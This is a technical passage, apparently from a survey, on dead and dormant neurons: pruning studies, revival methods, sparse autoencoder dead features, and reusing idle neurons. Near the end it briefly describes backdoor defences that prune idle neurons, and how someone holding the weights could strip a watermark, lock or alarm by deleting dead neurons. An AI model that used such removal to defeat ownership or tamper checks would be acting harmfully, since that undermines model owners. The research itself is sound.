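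Xu and colleagues went further and trained the constant. They learned one fixed vector for each sparsified layer, chosen to bring the model's predictions back towards the original ones, and added it to the bias. On Llama3-8B this lowered perplexity from 8.34 to 7.83 with 50% of entries zeroed and from 11.62 to 9.63 with 60%, recovering about a third of the loss that zeroing had added. At 25% it was slightly worse than plain zeroing. The remaining two-thirds presumably came from removing information that varied with the input, which no constant can replace.

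### Changing one connection at a time

Instead of deleting a dead neuron, one can edit its weights.

Changing the output weights of a ReLU neuron has no effect while the neuron is silent, because its activation a is zero and so a·w_out is zero for any w_out. When an input makes the neuron fire, the model adds the new vector in proportion to the activation. Editing a smooth neuron's output weights changes the output immediately, by a times the change in w_out. With the activation of −0.067 from the gated example, an edit of length 1 moves the layer's output by 0.067, and one of length 100 moves it by 6.7.

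Changing a dead neuron's input weights or bias can make it fire. Suppose its score never rises above −m on the tested inputs, and no input to the layer is longer than R. Adding Δb to the bias and Δw to the weights raises the score by at most Δb + (length of Δw) × R, so the neuron stays silent on those inputs if this total is no more than m. For example, if a model normalises a residual stream of width 4,096 with a gain of 1, R is 64. A neuron with m = 2 then stays silent after a weight change of length 0.03, which raises the score by at most 1.92. A change of length 0.1 could raise the score by 6.4, but only for an input pointing exactly along the change. An input in a random direction would typically change it by about 0.1.

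A neuron with zero output weights contributes nothing, even when it fires. Setting those weights to zero first means that later changes to its input weights or bias don't affect the network's output. In a gated layer with a ReLU gate, changing the second set of input weights also has no effect while the gate is off.

These edits don't change the activations of other neurons in the same layer, because each neuron's activation is computed using only its own rows of the input matrices. The edits' effects reach later layers through the residual stream.

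Reordering the neurons in a layer changes the weights but not the function the network computes. The layer's output is a sum over its neurons, and the order of a sum doesn't matter, so any order works as long as each neuron keeps its own input weights, bias and output weights. The same neurons are still dead after reordering, but a list that identifies them by position will be wrong.

The second is rescaling. For any positive c, max(0, cz) = c·max(0, z), so multiplying a ReLU neuron's input weights and bias by c and dividing its output weights by c leaves its contribution unchanged. With c = 10, a neuron with score 0.3 and a single output weight of 2 becomes one with score 3 and output weight 0.2, and it still contributes 0.6. SiLU lacks this property, since SiLU(1) is 0.73 while SiLU(10)/10 is almost exactly 1. A gated layer can be rescaled even with a SiLU gate, because the second score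 enters the product linearly. Multiplying that score's weights by any non-zero c and dividing the output weights by c leaves the layer's output unchanged.

Rescaling can mislead tests that apply a fixed threshold to activations alone or to output weights alone. If a ReLU neuron that regularly reaches an activation of 5 is rescaled with c = 1/1,000, its activation peaks at 0.005. That is below the 0.01 limit used by Dufort-Labbé and colleagues, yet the neuron does exactly what it did before. Rescaling doesn't change the removal bound, because the bound multiplies activations by output weights. It doesn't change an exact count of zeros either, because c is positive and the score keeps its sign.

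### What pruning experiments found

The oldest large experiment on idle neurons is in *Network Trimming* (Hu, Peng and colleagues, 2016), which studied VGG-16, an image classifier. *Network Trimming* computed each neuron's average percentage of zeros, the share of its activations that were exactly zero over ImageNet's 50,000 validation images. It counted each convolutional filter as one neuron and included every position in the image. In 631 neurons the share was above 90%, which means they were idle most of the time but not dead.

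"Network Trimming" pruned neurons whose percentage of zero outputs was more than one standard deviation above their layer's average. The first round cut one convolutional layer from 512 filters to 488 and one fully connected layer from 4,096 neurons to 3,477. Top-5 accuracy, the share of images whose true label is among the model's five best guesses, fell from 88.44% to 85.90%, and further training raised it to 90.28%. After six rounds the network had fewer than half its original parameters and scored 89.79%.

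Removing about 640 neurons that were zero on roughly nine inputs in ten lowered accuracy by 2.5 points, to 85.90%, so such neurons do contribute on the remaining inputs. The rise to 90.28% after extra training is weak evidence that they were redundant, because the original network apparently got no extra training for comparison. How often the neurons were zero was also measured on the images normally used to report ImageNet accuracy, which makes the test easier than one on fresh images.

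Trimming four groups of layers at once cut top-5 accuracy from 88.44% to 46.65%, a much larger drop than trimming two layers caused. Further training raised it to 89.58%, but recovery was slower than with two layers. Losses can therefore compound when layers that seem expendable individually are trimmed together, though retraining can repair them.

Hu and colleagues also trimmed a small digit classifier and retrained it from random weights. In the trimmed layer, 40 of 420 neurons were zero more than 90% of the time, compared with 33 of 500 in the original layer. When they kept the surviving weights instead, a layer of similar size had no such neurons. Wild and Anderson's narrower language model behaved the same way. The survey *Methods for Pruning Deep Neural Networks* (2020) also records a preference for fine-tuning over retraining from scratch.

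Dufort-Labbé and colleagues tested neurons that were much closer to dead. Their method, Demon Pruning, encourages neurons to die by adding a penalty and a little noise during training, and every 1,000 steps it deletes those that were inactive on a sample of training images. They ran the same training for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with and without the deletions. With Adam, accuracy and sparsity barely differed. With SGD and momentum, the runs without deletion were less sparse, but accuracy was almost the same. So being able to revive those neurons later was unnecessary, at least for this task.

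On ImageNet, a ResNet-50 trained with Adam reached 74.98% accuracy with all its neurons, 71.52% after losing 62% of them, and 66.34% after losing 74%. The best competing method reached 68.67% with about as many remaining weights as the 71.52% network. Deleting dead neurons made almost no difference in the smaller network, so most of the 3.5-point loss at 62% probably comes from the pressure that killed so many neurons rather than from deleting them.

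The method was also tested on Leaky ReLU networks, where it deleted neurons whose activations were negative on every example in a large batch. Such a neuron still passes on 5% of its score, so removing it always changes the next layer's input. Even so, the method beat its competitors with Adam and matched them with SGD.

The closest equivalent for language models is Wild and Anderson's masking run, which silenced about 30% of all neurons with no measurable loss of accuracy. Together, the experiments support removing neurons that are silent on a good sample of inputs, if average accuracy is the only concern.

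### A few neurons that a model cannot lose

The share of neurons removed does not reliably predict the damage. In *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, Qin, Lyu and colleagues (2025) looked for the smallest set of neurons whose removal would break a language model. They added random noise to a model's input 100 times and ranked neurons by how much their activations changed. They then set neurons to zero in ranked order, adding one at each step, until perplexity had risen at least tenfold.

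Masking between 3 and 45 neurons was enough to severely degrade the output of 21 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. In Gemma-7B, masking three neurons raised perplexity on Wikipedia text from 9.98 to 6.25 × 10²¹. Guessing uniformly among Gemma's roughly 256,000 tokens would give a perplexity of 256,000, so the damaged model was confidently predicting the wrong tokens. Three models with about 70 billion parameters dropped to zero on all seven benchmarks. The damage was milder in others, such as Qwen2.5-32B, where masking 45 neurons raised perplexity from 7.40 to 101.

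Masking most of these neurons one at a time had little effect. When they were masked cumulatively, perplexity stayed near normal until almost the whole set was masked, then jumped. Removing up to 1,000 random neurons raised perplexity only gradually. This is the strongest evidence for testing sets together, since testing one neuron at a time would have suggested that most of these neurons were safe to remove, even though removing the whole set destroys the model.

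Qin and colleagues use "neuron" in a different sense, counting over 1.1 billion of them in a 72-billion-parameter model that has only a few million hidden feed-forward units. Most of the critical ones are in the output of the down-projection, the matrix that holds the output weights, so masking one probably blocks a whole coordinate of what the layer writes to the residual stream. The search picks neurons whose activations change most, so a dead-neuron test should never select them unless it has an indexing error. Zeroing may also exaggerate the effect. If the masked values are large and nearly constant, as some known outliers in language models are, replacing them with their average might do far less harm. Qin and colleagues tested only scaling the values, and full masking did the most damage.

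### Silent on the test data, needed later

Some neurons in OPT detect a single word and look dead on any text without it. Voita and colleagues examined what these neurons write to the residual stream. In the largest model, one neuron around the sixth layer fires on "weather" and its spelling variants. It raises the scores of likely next words, such as "patterns" and "conditions", and lowers the score of "weather" itself. Over 80% of the single-word detectors also lower the score of their own trigger word. Deleting the "weather" neuron would not affect the output on a sample without the word, but it would slightly impair the model's text about weather.

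Deleting a neuron that rarely fires can do damage that barely changes the average loss. Suppose a neuron fires on one token in ten million, and deleting it raises the loss on that token by 5 nats, which makes the correct token about 150 times less likely. The average loss rises by only 0.0000005, and a perplexity of 6.75 becomes 6.750003. A benchmark that reports the average would not detect this change, even though the model's predictions are much worse whenever the neuron is needed.

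*Batch-wise Adaptive Pruning* (2026) plots feed-forward activations in a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model as it solves mathematics and science problems. The plots show that important neurons periodically fall silent and fire again during a long answer. A mask fixed early in the answer would remove neurons that the model uses later, so the method updates its mask as the model generates the answer.

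Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019), in *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, give the best measurements of uneven damage, though they pruned small weights rather than dead neurons. They removed the smallest weights of a ResNet-50 during training, and trained 30 networks at each pruning level to separate real differences from chance. They then compared the change in accuracy on each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes with the overall change, and counted the images on which the pruned networks' most common answer differed from that of the unpruned networks.

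| Change to the network | Top-1 accuracy | Classes with a significant change | Images with a changed answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.68% | – | – |
| 30% of weights removed | 76.46% | 68 | 1,819 |
| 50% removed | 75.87% | 170 | 2,193 |
| 70% removed | 75.02% | 372 | 3,073 |
| 90% removed | 72.60% | 637 | 5,136 |
| Weights stored in 16 bits | 76.65% | 58 | 2,019 |

Removing 90% of the weights lowered overall accuracy by four percentage points, but it changed the relative accuracy of almost two-thirds of the classes and the network's answer on one image in ten. The losses were concentrated in a few classes and were larger than the gains elsewhere. On images with added noise, accuracy fell much further, by as much as 40% relative to the unpruned network on one type of noise.

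The smaller counts need a correction for chance, because at the 5% significance level used, about 50 of 1,000 classes would count as changed even if pruning did nothing. Storing weights in 16 bits should alter almost no answers, yet 58 classes and 2,019 images were counted as affected. The figures for 30% pruning are therefore close to what random variation between training runs would produce, and the evidence is clear only at higher pruning levels.

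The affected images were already harder for the unpruned networks, which classified 39.8% of them correctly, compared with 76.8% of all images. In a study with 85 people, 20% of the affected images had a wrong or inadequate label, compared with 9% of the others, and 44% required a fine distinction between similar classes, compared with 9% of the others. So part of the "forgetting" consists of changed predictions on ambiguous images.

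In newer work, rare features often survived pruning better than frequent ones, which complicates the idea that rare features are lost first. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó, 2026) compares sparse autoencoders trained on language models before and after weight pruning to see which features survive. In Gemma 3 1B with the smallest 30% of weights removed, 76.0% of the rarest fifth of features survived, compared with 14.6% of the most frequent fifth. In 11 of 17 conditions, survival fell at every step from the rarest fifth to the most frequent.

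This is less reassuring than it looks, because the model's perplexity had already risen from 64 to 333 in that condition. A feature "survived" if the new autoencoder had a closely matching direction, even if the model no longer used it correctly. Borobia and colleagues found that survival did not predict a feature's effect on the output. They propose that rare features rely on a few weights that other features do not share, so scattered cuts tend to miss them. That same property makes removing whole neurons dangerous. If a rare feature depends on one dedicated neuron, like the word detectors in OPT, deleting that neuron deletes the feature.

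Ablation results on rare tokens support the worry. In *Distributed Specialization*, Liu, Wang and Li (2025) fixed last-layer neurons at their average activation, one at a time, in several GPT-2 and Pythia models, and measured the change in loss on about 25,000 tokens. About 1% of the neurons had an unusually large influence on rare tokens, and they found no such group for common tokens. They left out the very rarest tokens, which are the most likely to be missing from a test set, because results on them were unstable.

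### What to test again after a removal

Before deleting anything for good, it helps to leave the neurons in place and log every occasion on which one of them fires on new text. A firing identifies the neuron and the input together, which a drop in a benchmark score never does. Once the neurons are out, these checks cover the failures described above:

- **Raw outputs on the original sample.** If the neurons were exactly zero there, the two models' outputs should agree up to rounding. A larger gap means an error in the edit, such as deleting the wrong row.
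- **The whole set at once.** Passing one neuron at a time, or one layer at a time, is not enough.
- **The worst tokens.** Compare the two models' predicted probabilities token by token and read the cases that differ most. This needs no labels, so it works on any text.
- **Separate scores by kind of input.** Languages, programming languages, rare words, opening tokens, misspelt text and long generated answers each need their own figure. So does behaviour that ordinary text seldom triggers, such as refusing a harmful request.
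- **A baseline for chance.** Where the removal involved retraining, train the original network for the same extra steps and count how often its answers change too.
- **Everything above after further training.** It can wake neurons that were silent before.

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen cue, or trigger. Some defences against backdoors prune idle neurons to change the network's output on rare inputs, because a backdoor's trigger is a rare input.

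## Can dead neurons be revived or given new work?

Gradient descent can rarely revive a dead ReLU neuron, but editing its weights directly can make it fire again. Researchers mostly do this during training, when a revived neuron only has to become useful. Giving an idle neuron in a finished model a new job is harder, because the model also has to keep doing everything it did before. Most revival methods preserve existing behaviour only at the moment of the edit.

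### Dormant neurons in reinforcement learning

A reinforcement learning agent learns by trial and error from data it generates itself. As the agent improves, this data changes, and so do the training targets, which partly consist of the agent's own estimates of future reward. Each change can kill more ReLU neurons. Sokar and colleagues found that dormant neurons accumulate in these agents during training.

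The same neurons tend to stay dormant. In *PRIME*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2026) trained a controller for a team of simulated drones that provide phone coverage after a disaster. Its four hidden layers had 32 ReLU neurons each. About 60% of one layer was dormant, and between 14% and 58% of the others. Almost every neuron that was dormant at one checkpoint had been dormant at the one before. The controller's objective changed eight times during training, and the dormant share never recovered. The 60% layer looked the same in a run whose objective never changed, so shifting goals can't be the whole cause. Many of these neurons were probably still somewhat active, because Qiu and colleagues counted a neuron as dormant below half its layer's average activation, whereas Sokar and colleagues had reset neurons at 0.025 or 0.1 of the average.

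Sokar and colleagues' remedy, ReDo (for recycling dormant neurons), repeats four steps at regular intervals:

1. Compute every neuron's dormancy score on a batch of data.
2. Pick the neurons whose score is at or below the threshold.
3. Replace their input weights with fresh random ones, drawn as at the start of training.
4. Set their output weights to zero.

For a dead ReLU neuron the reset leaves the layer's output unchanged, and for most dormant ones it changes the output little.

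Training can still update the reset neuron. The gradient for the output weights is a·δ, where a is the neuron's activation and δ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output. This is non-zero as soon as the neuron fires. The gradient for the input weights contains the factor w_out·δ, which is zero at first, so the first step changes only the output weights. With a single output, a = 0.8, δ = 0.5 and a learning rate of 0.1, the output weight goes from 0 to −0.04, and the neuron now contributes −0.032. From the next step on, the input weights receive a gradient too. If the input weights had also been set to zero, a would be zero and neither set of weights would ever receive a gradient.

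Reviving a dead neuron requires extra care with Adam. After a neuron has been dead for thousands of steps, Adam's running averages of its gradient and squared gradient are close to zero. With the usual decay rates of 0.9 and 0.999, the first new gradient then produces a step of (1 − 0.9)/√(1 − 0.999), or 3.2 times the learning rate, and the next few steps are larger. Resetting both averages and their step count for that neuron reduces the first step to the learning rate.

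Sokar and colleagues reported that ReDo reduced dormancy and improved their agents' performance. Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) showed in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* that networks trained on a long sequence of tasks gradually lose their ability to learn, called plasticity, until they do no better than a shallow network. Their method, continual backpropagation, resets a small fraction of the least-used neurons throughout training. It measures use as the size of a neuron's activation times the total size of its output weights, averaged over recent steps.

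A freshly reset neuron scores zero by this measure because its output weights are zero, so the method exempts new neurons from replacement for a while. In one setting for an image classifier, the exemption lasts 1,000 steps and the method replaces a fraction 10⁻⁵ of a layer per step, or about one neuron every 200 steps in a layer of 512. Unlike ReDo, it replaces neurons even if none are dormant.

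In *Load Balancing Neurons*, Robine, Höftmann and Harmeling (2026) ran both methods on the two image benchmarks from Dohare and colleagues. In the first, a small network learns 2,000 tasks in a row, and in each it must tell two ImageNet classes apart. In the second, a ResNet-18 starts with five of the 100 classes in CIFAR-100 and gets five more at a time. The table gives accuracy on the last 100 tasks of the first benchmark and the last few of the second.

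| Method | Two-class tasks | Growing set of classes |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 79.0% | 74.4% |
| ReDo | 81.7% | 72.7% |
| Continual backpropagation | 88.8% | 76.7% |
| New network for every task | – | 76.6% |
| Batch normalisation and L2 penalty, no resets | 88.8% | – |
| Load balancing (explained below) | 89.8% | 78.0% |

Ordinary training on the second benchmark already includes batch normalisation and an L2 penalty. On the first benchmark, load balancing is used in addition to both.

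ReDo did badly here even though Robine and colleagues tuned its threshold and interval. On the second benchmark it ended with 62.3% of neurons dormant, compared with 50.0% for ordinary training. One possible reason is that a reset neuron is trained with the same learning rate and data that made it dormant before. The result doesn't contradict Sokar and colleagues, because their agents used different networks and a different training signal, but it shows that ReDo's benefit doesn't carry over to every setting.

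### Is dormancy a cause or a symptom?

The argument that dormancy causes lost plasticity is that neurons without a gradient cannot learn, so a network with many of them has less capacity for the next task. If dormancy were the main cause, removing it should restore most of the network's ability to learn.

On the two-class tasks, ReDo removed nearly all the neurons with firing rates around zero but gained only 2.7 points, while continual backpropagation gained 9.8. Many neurons in the ReDo network ended up firing on 75% to 95% of inputs. A ReLU that is always on passes its input through unchanged, so a layer of neurons that fire this often is close to linear. These neurons also add little to the network, but a dormancy count doesn't detect them. Batch normalisation with an L2 penalty matched continual backpropagation without resetting any neurons.

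Networks can also lose plasticity with all their neurons alive. *SingularClip* (Kastner, De La Vega and Farahmand, 2026) lists dormant neurons as one of several known mechanisms. Another is that Adam's running averages still reflect the previous task. A third arises from normalisation layers, which make a network's output insensitive to the overall size of its weights. Gradients then shrink as the weights grow, so each step changes the network less.

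Kastner and colleagues describe another mechanism. A layer sends its error signal backwards through the transpose of its weight matrix, which multiplies each component of the signal by one of the matrix's singular values. These values spread apart during training. If a new task's error signal lies along a direction whose singular value is 0.01, the layers below receive a hundredth of it, no matter how many neurons fire.

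To test this, they started networks with only d singular values at full strength and the rest at 10⁻⁵, rescaling the weights to keep their total size the same. The smaller d was, the more steps the networks took to fit a set of handwritten digits. That experiment doesn't fully separate the two explanations, because small d can also produce dead neurons. At d = 1, each neuron's first-layer score is almost exactly a fixed multiple of a single number computed from the image. If that number has the same sign on every image, about half the neurons are dead (ignoring biases). The proof avoids this problem because it concerns a two-layer linear network, which has no ReLUs to die. There, the time needed to learn a new task can grow at least as fast as the logarithm of the ratio between the largest and smallest singular values.

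Large weights are a poor indicator of how many neurons are dormant. On the task with a growing set of classes, Robine and colleagues found that the networks with the most dormant neurons had the smallest weights, with a rank correlation of −0.95 across eight methods. Weight decay keeps shrinking the weights of a neuron that receives no gradient, so small weights on this task were a sign of dead neurons.

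The most direct evidence for a causal role comes from a related condition. In *Stagnant Neuron*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026) weakened the gradients of chosen neurons without changing their activations, in a one-step, two-agent game. The more neurons they treated this way, the worse the network estimated the game's payoffs. So weakening neurons' gradients harms learning, at least in a tiny network.

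Sokar and colleagues' pruning test shows only that the dormant neurons contributed nothing, which leaves open whether live neurons in their place would have helped. The evidence suggests that widespread dormancy is enough to slow learning, but that reversing it is often not enough to restore learning, because the conditions that silence neurons also do other damage.

### Choosing neurons by gradient, or adjusting them gradually

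A neuron can have a tiny activation and a large gradient. If a ReLU neuron outputs 0.01 on every input, its slope is still 1, so the optimiser can change it as easily as one with an activation of 5. Resetting it would discard whatever it was learning.

Qiu and colleagues measured how often this happens. In the first layer of the drones' policy network, about 45% of the neurons were dormant, but only about 17% had a gradient below 0.08 of the layer's average. So at least 28 of every 45 dormant neurons, or 62%, were still receiving a gradient above that cut-off. The gap is partly due to the thresholds, since the activation threshold (0.5) is about six times looser than the gradient threshold. A stricter activation threshold would have flagged fewer neurons that were still learning.

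PRIME resets a neuron only if it fails both tests. It pools data from all the drones because the same neuron can be dormant on one drone's observations and active on another's. This was true of 5% to 18% of the neurons in the policy layers. Compared with the same controller without resets, PRIME raised the average return over the middle half of the results by 24.9% and cut the dormant share from 40–45% to 10–20%. Replacing the gradient signal or the pooling affected the results, but using a different reset procedure made little difference. The extra test changes nothing for ReLU neurons that are exactly dead.

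*Stagnant Neuron* instead divides the size of the gradient for a neuron's input weights by the size of those weights. A neuron is stagnant if this ratio is below 0.25 times the layer's average. If two neurons have gradients of size 0.1 and weights of size 0.5 and 10, their ratios are 0.2 and 0.01, so the second needs twenty times as many plain gradient steps to change by the same proportion. The second neuron may still fire strongly, in which case a dormancy score would miss it. The ratio is less informative with Adam, which rescales small gradients before taking a step.

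Liu and colleagues do not overwrite a stagnant neuron. Their method, KNIFE, replaces it with three neurons that read the same inputs:

- a frozen copy of the original;
- a new neuron with random input and output weights, which is the only one that trains;
- a frozen copy of the new neuron with its output weights negated.

The last two cancel exactly at the start, so the output is unchanged for every input. The new neuron's input and output weights both receive gradients from the first step, whereas ReDo sets the output weights to zero, so the input weights receive no gradient until the second step.

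KNIFE beat ReDo, continual backpropagation and several other methods on StarCraft team-combat tasks. ReDo also did better when it picked stagnant neurons instead of dormant ones. But KNIFE preserves the original behaviour only temporarily. To save memory, it gradually shrinks the frozen neurons, including the copy that holds that behaviour, and deletes them when their weights approach zero.

Load balancing avoids resets. Robine and colleagues add an offset to each neuron's score just before the activation function and track the neuron's firing rate over recent batches. The offset rises by 0.001 per batch when the rate is below a target range and falls by the same amount when it is above. Gradient updates do not change the offset. A dead neuron whose highest score is −0.2 would start to fire after about 200 batches, with its learned weights intact.

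The usual target firing rate is 50%, because a neuron's on-or-off state then carries the most information, one bit per input. It carries 0.29 bits at a firing rate of 5% and none at 0%. Load balancing gave the highest accuracy in the table above on both benchmarks and left fewer than 5% of neurons dormant on the second. It also had the best score on four of six Atari games and tied for the best on the other two.

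The 50% target does not suit every network. The best network on the two-class tasks reached 91.2% accuracy using layer normalisation without the learned scale and shift, and its firing rates were spread over the whole range from 0 to 100%. Forcing them to 50% lowered its accuracy by half a point. Language models are even further from that target. In the sparse model described earlier, only about 0.5% of the neurons fire on an average token, with almost no loss of accuracy.

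### Reviving neurons in a sparse language model

That sparse model is also where revival has had its clearest test in language models. Cetin and colleagues tried to revive the neurons that the L1 penalty was killing. After every training step, they changed the gate weights of each neuron that had been silent throughout the step:

new gate weights = 0.9 × old gate weights + 0.1 × fresh random noise,

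where the noise has the same standard deviation, 0.02, as the weights at the start of training.

One such change barely turns the weight vector, but the changes add up. If the neuron stays silent, its old weights shrink by half after seven steps and by 90% after 22. The noise that replaces them averages many independent draws, so its standard deviation settles at 0.02 × √(0.01/0.19), or about 0.005, which is smaller than that of the initial weights. A neuron that becomes active again therefore has weak gate weights and a small activation, which limits the disruption to the rest of the network. Its output weights are unchanged, so it immediately writes to the residual stream, unlike a neuron reset by ReDo.

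With the noise, almost no neurons died. Mean accuracy on the seven benchmarks was 46.6%, against 46.2% with the penalty alone. The noise changed the loss on text by only 0.001 and left the average number of active neurons per token unchanged. Bringing back nearly a third of the neurons left the model's predictions about as good as before. The 0.4-point gain in accuracy is weak evidence of an improvement, since other differences of this size in the same work look like chance.

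The procedure itself also partly accounts for the near-absence of dead neurons. The noise continues until a neuron fires at least once in a step of about a million tokens, after which the neuron no longer counts as dead. A neuron can meet that criterion without doing anything useful. The unchanged average suggests that the revived neurons fire rarely, but it doesn't show whether they are specialised or fire by accident. Ablating them as a group, on text that makes them fire, would distinguish these cases.

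### Dead features in sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder learns a large dictionary of directions, called features. Its encoder (one linear layer and a ReLU) computes how strongly each feature is present in an activation vector, and its decoder sums the features, weighted by those strengths, to rebuild the vector. Features die by the same mechanism as ReLU neurons.

Common remedies give dead features an artificial training signal. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) use an auxiliary loss that trains the highest-scoring dead features to reconstruct whatever the live ones missed. In their tests, up to 90% of features died without countermeasures. Their largest autoencoder, which had 16 million features and used this loss along with other safeguards, ended with 7% dead.

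Chaudhry and colleagues give a geometric explanation of why so many features die. A dictionary with far more features than the vector has dimensions must contain some that point in similar directions. The ideal sparse code for an input solves a least-squares problem with an L1 penalty, and this solution is more sensitive to small changes in the input when the active features are harder to tell apart. For two unit-length features with cosine similarity ρ, the sensitivity is proportional to 1/(1 − ρ), which is 2 at ρ = 0.5 and 100 at ρ = 0.99. A slight change in the input can therefore shift the code from one near-duplicate feature to the other. A single linear layer with a ReLU cannot reproduce such jumps, so it tends to activate one near-duplicate and leave the other silent.

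They tested this with artificial data whose true features were known. Few learned features died under any method when the true features were unrelated. But when the true features shared a strong common component, 97.7% of learned features died in a TopK autoencoder, which keeps only the k largest activations per input, at k = 16. In their own design, which replaces the hard cut-off with an L1 penalty whose strength varies by feature and adds a small penalty on squared activations, 40.9% died. The table compares the two on real language models.

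| Model | Active features per token | Dead: TopK | Dead: new design | Variance explained: TopK | Variance explained: new design |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 70 million parameters | About 16 | 2.3% | 6.6% | 0.680 | 0.632 |
| Pythia, 70 million parameters | About 32 | 13.9% | 1.3% | 0.760 | 0.719 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | About 32 | 88.0% | 55.4% | 0.505 | 0.199 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | About 128 | 80.3% | 39.3% | 0.656 | 0.469 |

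The new design usually keeps more features alive, but it reconstructs the model's activations worse in every row, and much worse in Llama. The TopK autoencoders also had no auxiliary loss, so their death rates are weak evidence about autoencoders trained with one.

The artificial data supports the claim that similar features cause deaths, but it is less clear that the new design works for the stated reason. A squared penalty of 10⁻⁴ would lower the reaction of a pair with ρ = 0.99 only from 100 to 98. The varying L1 penalty is heaviest on rarely active features, which should kill more of them, so Chaudhry and colleagues phase it in slowly. A simpler explanation for the design's success may be that TopK trains only the k winners on each token, while an L1 design trains every feature with a positive score.

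Some neurons also seem dead only because the sampled texts don't activate them. Bouchacourt and Brison (2026), in *Explanations that Transfer*, trained autoencoders on embeddings of medical texts. In one with 3,072 features, 2,379 fired on enough texts in the training collection for them to interpret and test. On five other medical collections, the number they could test ranged from 1,779 to 2,336. A feature that seems inactive on one collection can be useful on another, as can a neuron that responds to a single word.

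### Training idle neurons on a new task

Idle units can also learn a new task after training on the old one has finished. New learning normally overwrites old learning, but two methods from the late 2010s avoid this by freezing the parts of the network that the old task uses.

In *PackNet*, Mallya and Lazebnik (2018) reuse individual weights. They train a network on the first task, set a large share of the smallest weights to zero, and briefly retrain the rest to recover the lost accuracy. They then freeze the retrained weights and train only the zeroed ones on the second task. They can repeat this for more tasks until no free weights remain. For each task, they store a mask that records which weights the task may use.

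The new weights can feed into neurons that the old task relies on, so the old task is unaffected only while its mask is applied. The mask sets every weight learned later to zero, so the network computes exactly what it did before, provided that the biases and normalisation statistics have not changed. PackNet therefore needs to be told which task each input belongs to so that it can apply the right mask.

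Golkar, Kagan and Cho (2019), in *Continual Learning via Neural Pruning*, work with whole neurons and remove the need for a mask in the hidden layers. They train with a penalty that leaves many neurons inactive and sort the neurons of each layer into a set A that the old task uses and a set I that it does not. The activations of the next layer's used neurons are

h′_A = f(W_AA·h_A + W_AI·h_I + b_A),

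where W_AA holds the weights from used neurons and W_AI those from idle ones. They set W_AI to zero and keep it there, and they freeze W_AA and b_A. Then h′_A depends only on h_A. The same argument applies to every layer, starting from the input, so the old neurons produce the same activations on every possible input, whatever the idle neurons learn. The idle neurons may still read from the old ones, which lets a new task build on old features. Each task has its own output layer.

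Setting W_AI to zero has the same effect on the old task as removing the idle neurons, so it preserves the old task's outputs exactly only on inputs where those neurons are silent. Golkar and colleagues also allow a looser cut-off, which counts neurons with a small average activation as idle. This frees more neurons for new tasks, but the old task loses a little accuracy once and none after that.

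This argument fails for a transformer, because its neurons all write to one shared residual stream. Every later attention head and feed-forward layer reads from that stream, so there is no separate block of weights W_AI to set to zero. Even if a reused neuron wrote only in a direction that nothing else read, normalisation would spread its effect. Adding a vector of length 5 at right angles to a residual vector of length 50 gives a length of 50.25, so after normalisation every other component is 0.5% smaller. The old behaviour therefore stays intact only if a switch turns the reused neurons off, as in PackNet, or if they stay silent on all the inputs that matter for that behaviour.

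### Reuse without side effects

An engineer who wants to train a group of dead ReLU neurons in a finished language model on a new task first needs to confirm that the group is expendable, by ablating all of it at once and running the tests described in the previous section. If the ablation passes, the engineer can set the neurons' output weights to zero and change their input weights freely.

Every weight outside the reused neurons has to stay fixed. Setting gradients to zero does not guarantee this, because weight decay and momentum can still move the weights. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁴ and a decay of 0.1, a weight with zero gradient loses about 10% of its size in 10,000 steps. Leaving the frozen weights out of the optimiser avoids both problems. Comparing the files saved before and after training can confirm that the weights stayed fixed, since every number outside the reused neurons should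 be identical to the last bit. If so, then on any input where no reused neuron fires, the new model's output equals that of the original with those neurons removed.

The reused neurons must also stay silent on old inputs. A safe way to ensure this is to choose their input weights and biases first, freeze them, and train only the output weights. For instance, suppose a neuron's score before adding the bias is at least 3 on the new task's inputs and at most 1 on a large sample of ordinary text. A bias of −2 then makes the neuron fire on the new inputs and keeps its score at or below −1 on the ordinary text, a margin of 1 below the firing threshold, and training the output weights cannot change that. The same holds for reused neurons in several layers, because if none of them fires on an old input, the residual stream for that input does not change. Training the input weights as well gives the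 neuron more freedom, but the engineer then has to measure its scores on ordinary text again afterwards, and can add a penalty during training whenever a score there rises above −1.

Testing whether a reused neuron stays silent requires text that was not used to choose the weights. If the neuron fires on none of 100,000 such documents, the 95% upper bound on its firing rate is about one in 33,000 documents of the same kind. Where it does fire, the change in the model's predictions shows whether the firing matters. Text that resembles the new task without belonging to it deserves the most attention, since a learned detector is most likely to make mistakes there.

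Neurons with smooth activations are never exactly silent, so the engineer should also cap the norm of their output weights during training, or switch the reused neurons to ReLU.

The engineer has to repeat these measurements after any further training of the whole model, which can use up a margin of 1.

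## Are dead neurons a sound place for a watermark, a lock or an alarm?

Idle neurons look like spare storage. In Rnj-1, about 5,600 neurons do almost nothing on English text, code and mathematics. Each has three weight vectors of 4,096 numbers, so together they hold roughly 69 million weights that barely affect the model's answers. A message identifying the owner needs perhaps 128 bits. Training a network on a second task usually makes it somewhat worse at the first, and using idle neurons seems to avoid this.

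The extra job could be one of three:

- A watermark proves ownership. A black-box watermark shows up in the model's answers to secret test inputs, called triggers. A white-box watermark sits in the weights or activations, so only someone who can open the model can read it.
- A lock makes the model useless to anyone without a key.
- An alarm reveals that someone has changed the weights.

The opponent in all three cases is someone who holds the weights, for example a thief or a customer who downloaded the file. This person can run the model on any text, edit any number and train the model further, but doesn't know the key or which neurons carry the mechanism. (A user who can only send prompts can't delete a neuron, wherever it sits.)

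### What removal costs

A mechanism inside a network is hard to remove only to the extent that removing it damages the network, and deleting dead neurons does almost no damage. An attacker therefore doesn't need to know which neurons carry the mechanism, or whether one exists. They can run the usual scan for dead neurons on varied text, delete every neuron it finds, and check the loss on other text.

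In Rnj-1, the opponent would lose 1.1% of the neurons, a far smaller share than the roughly 30% that Wild and Anderson's small model could do without.

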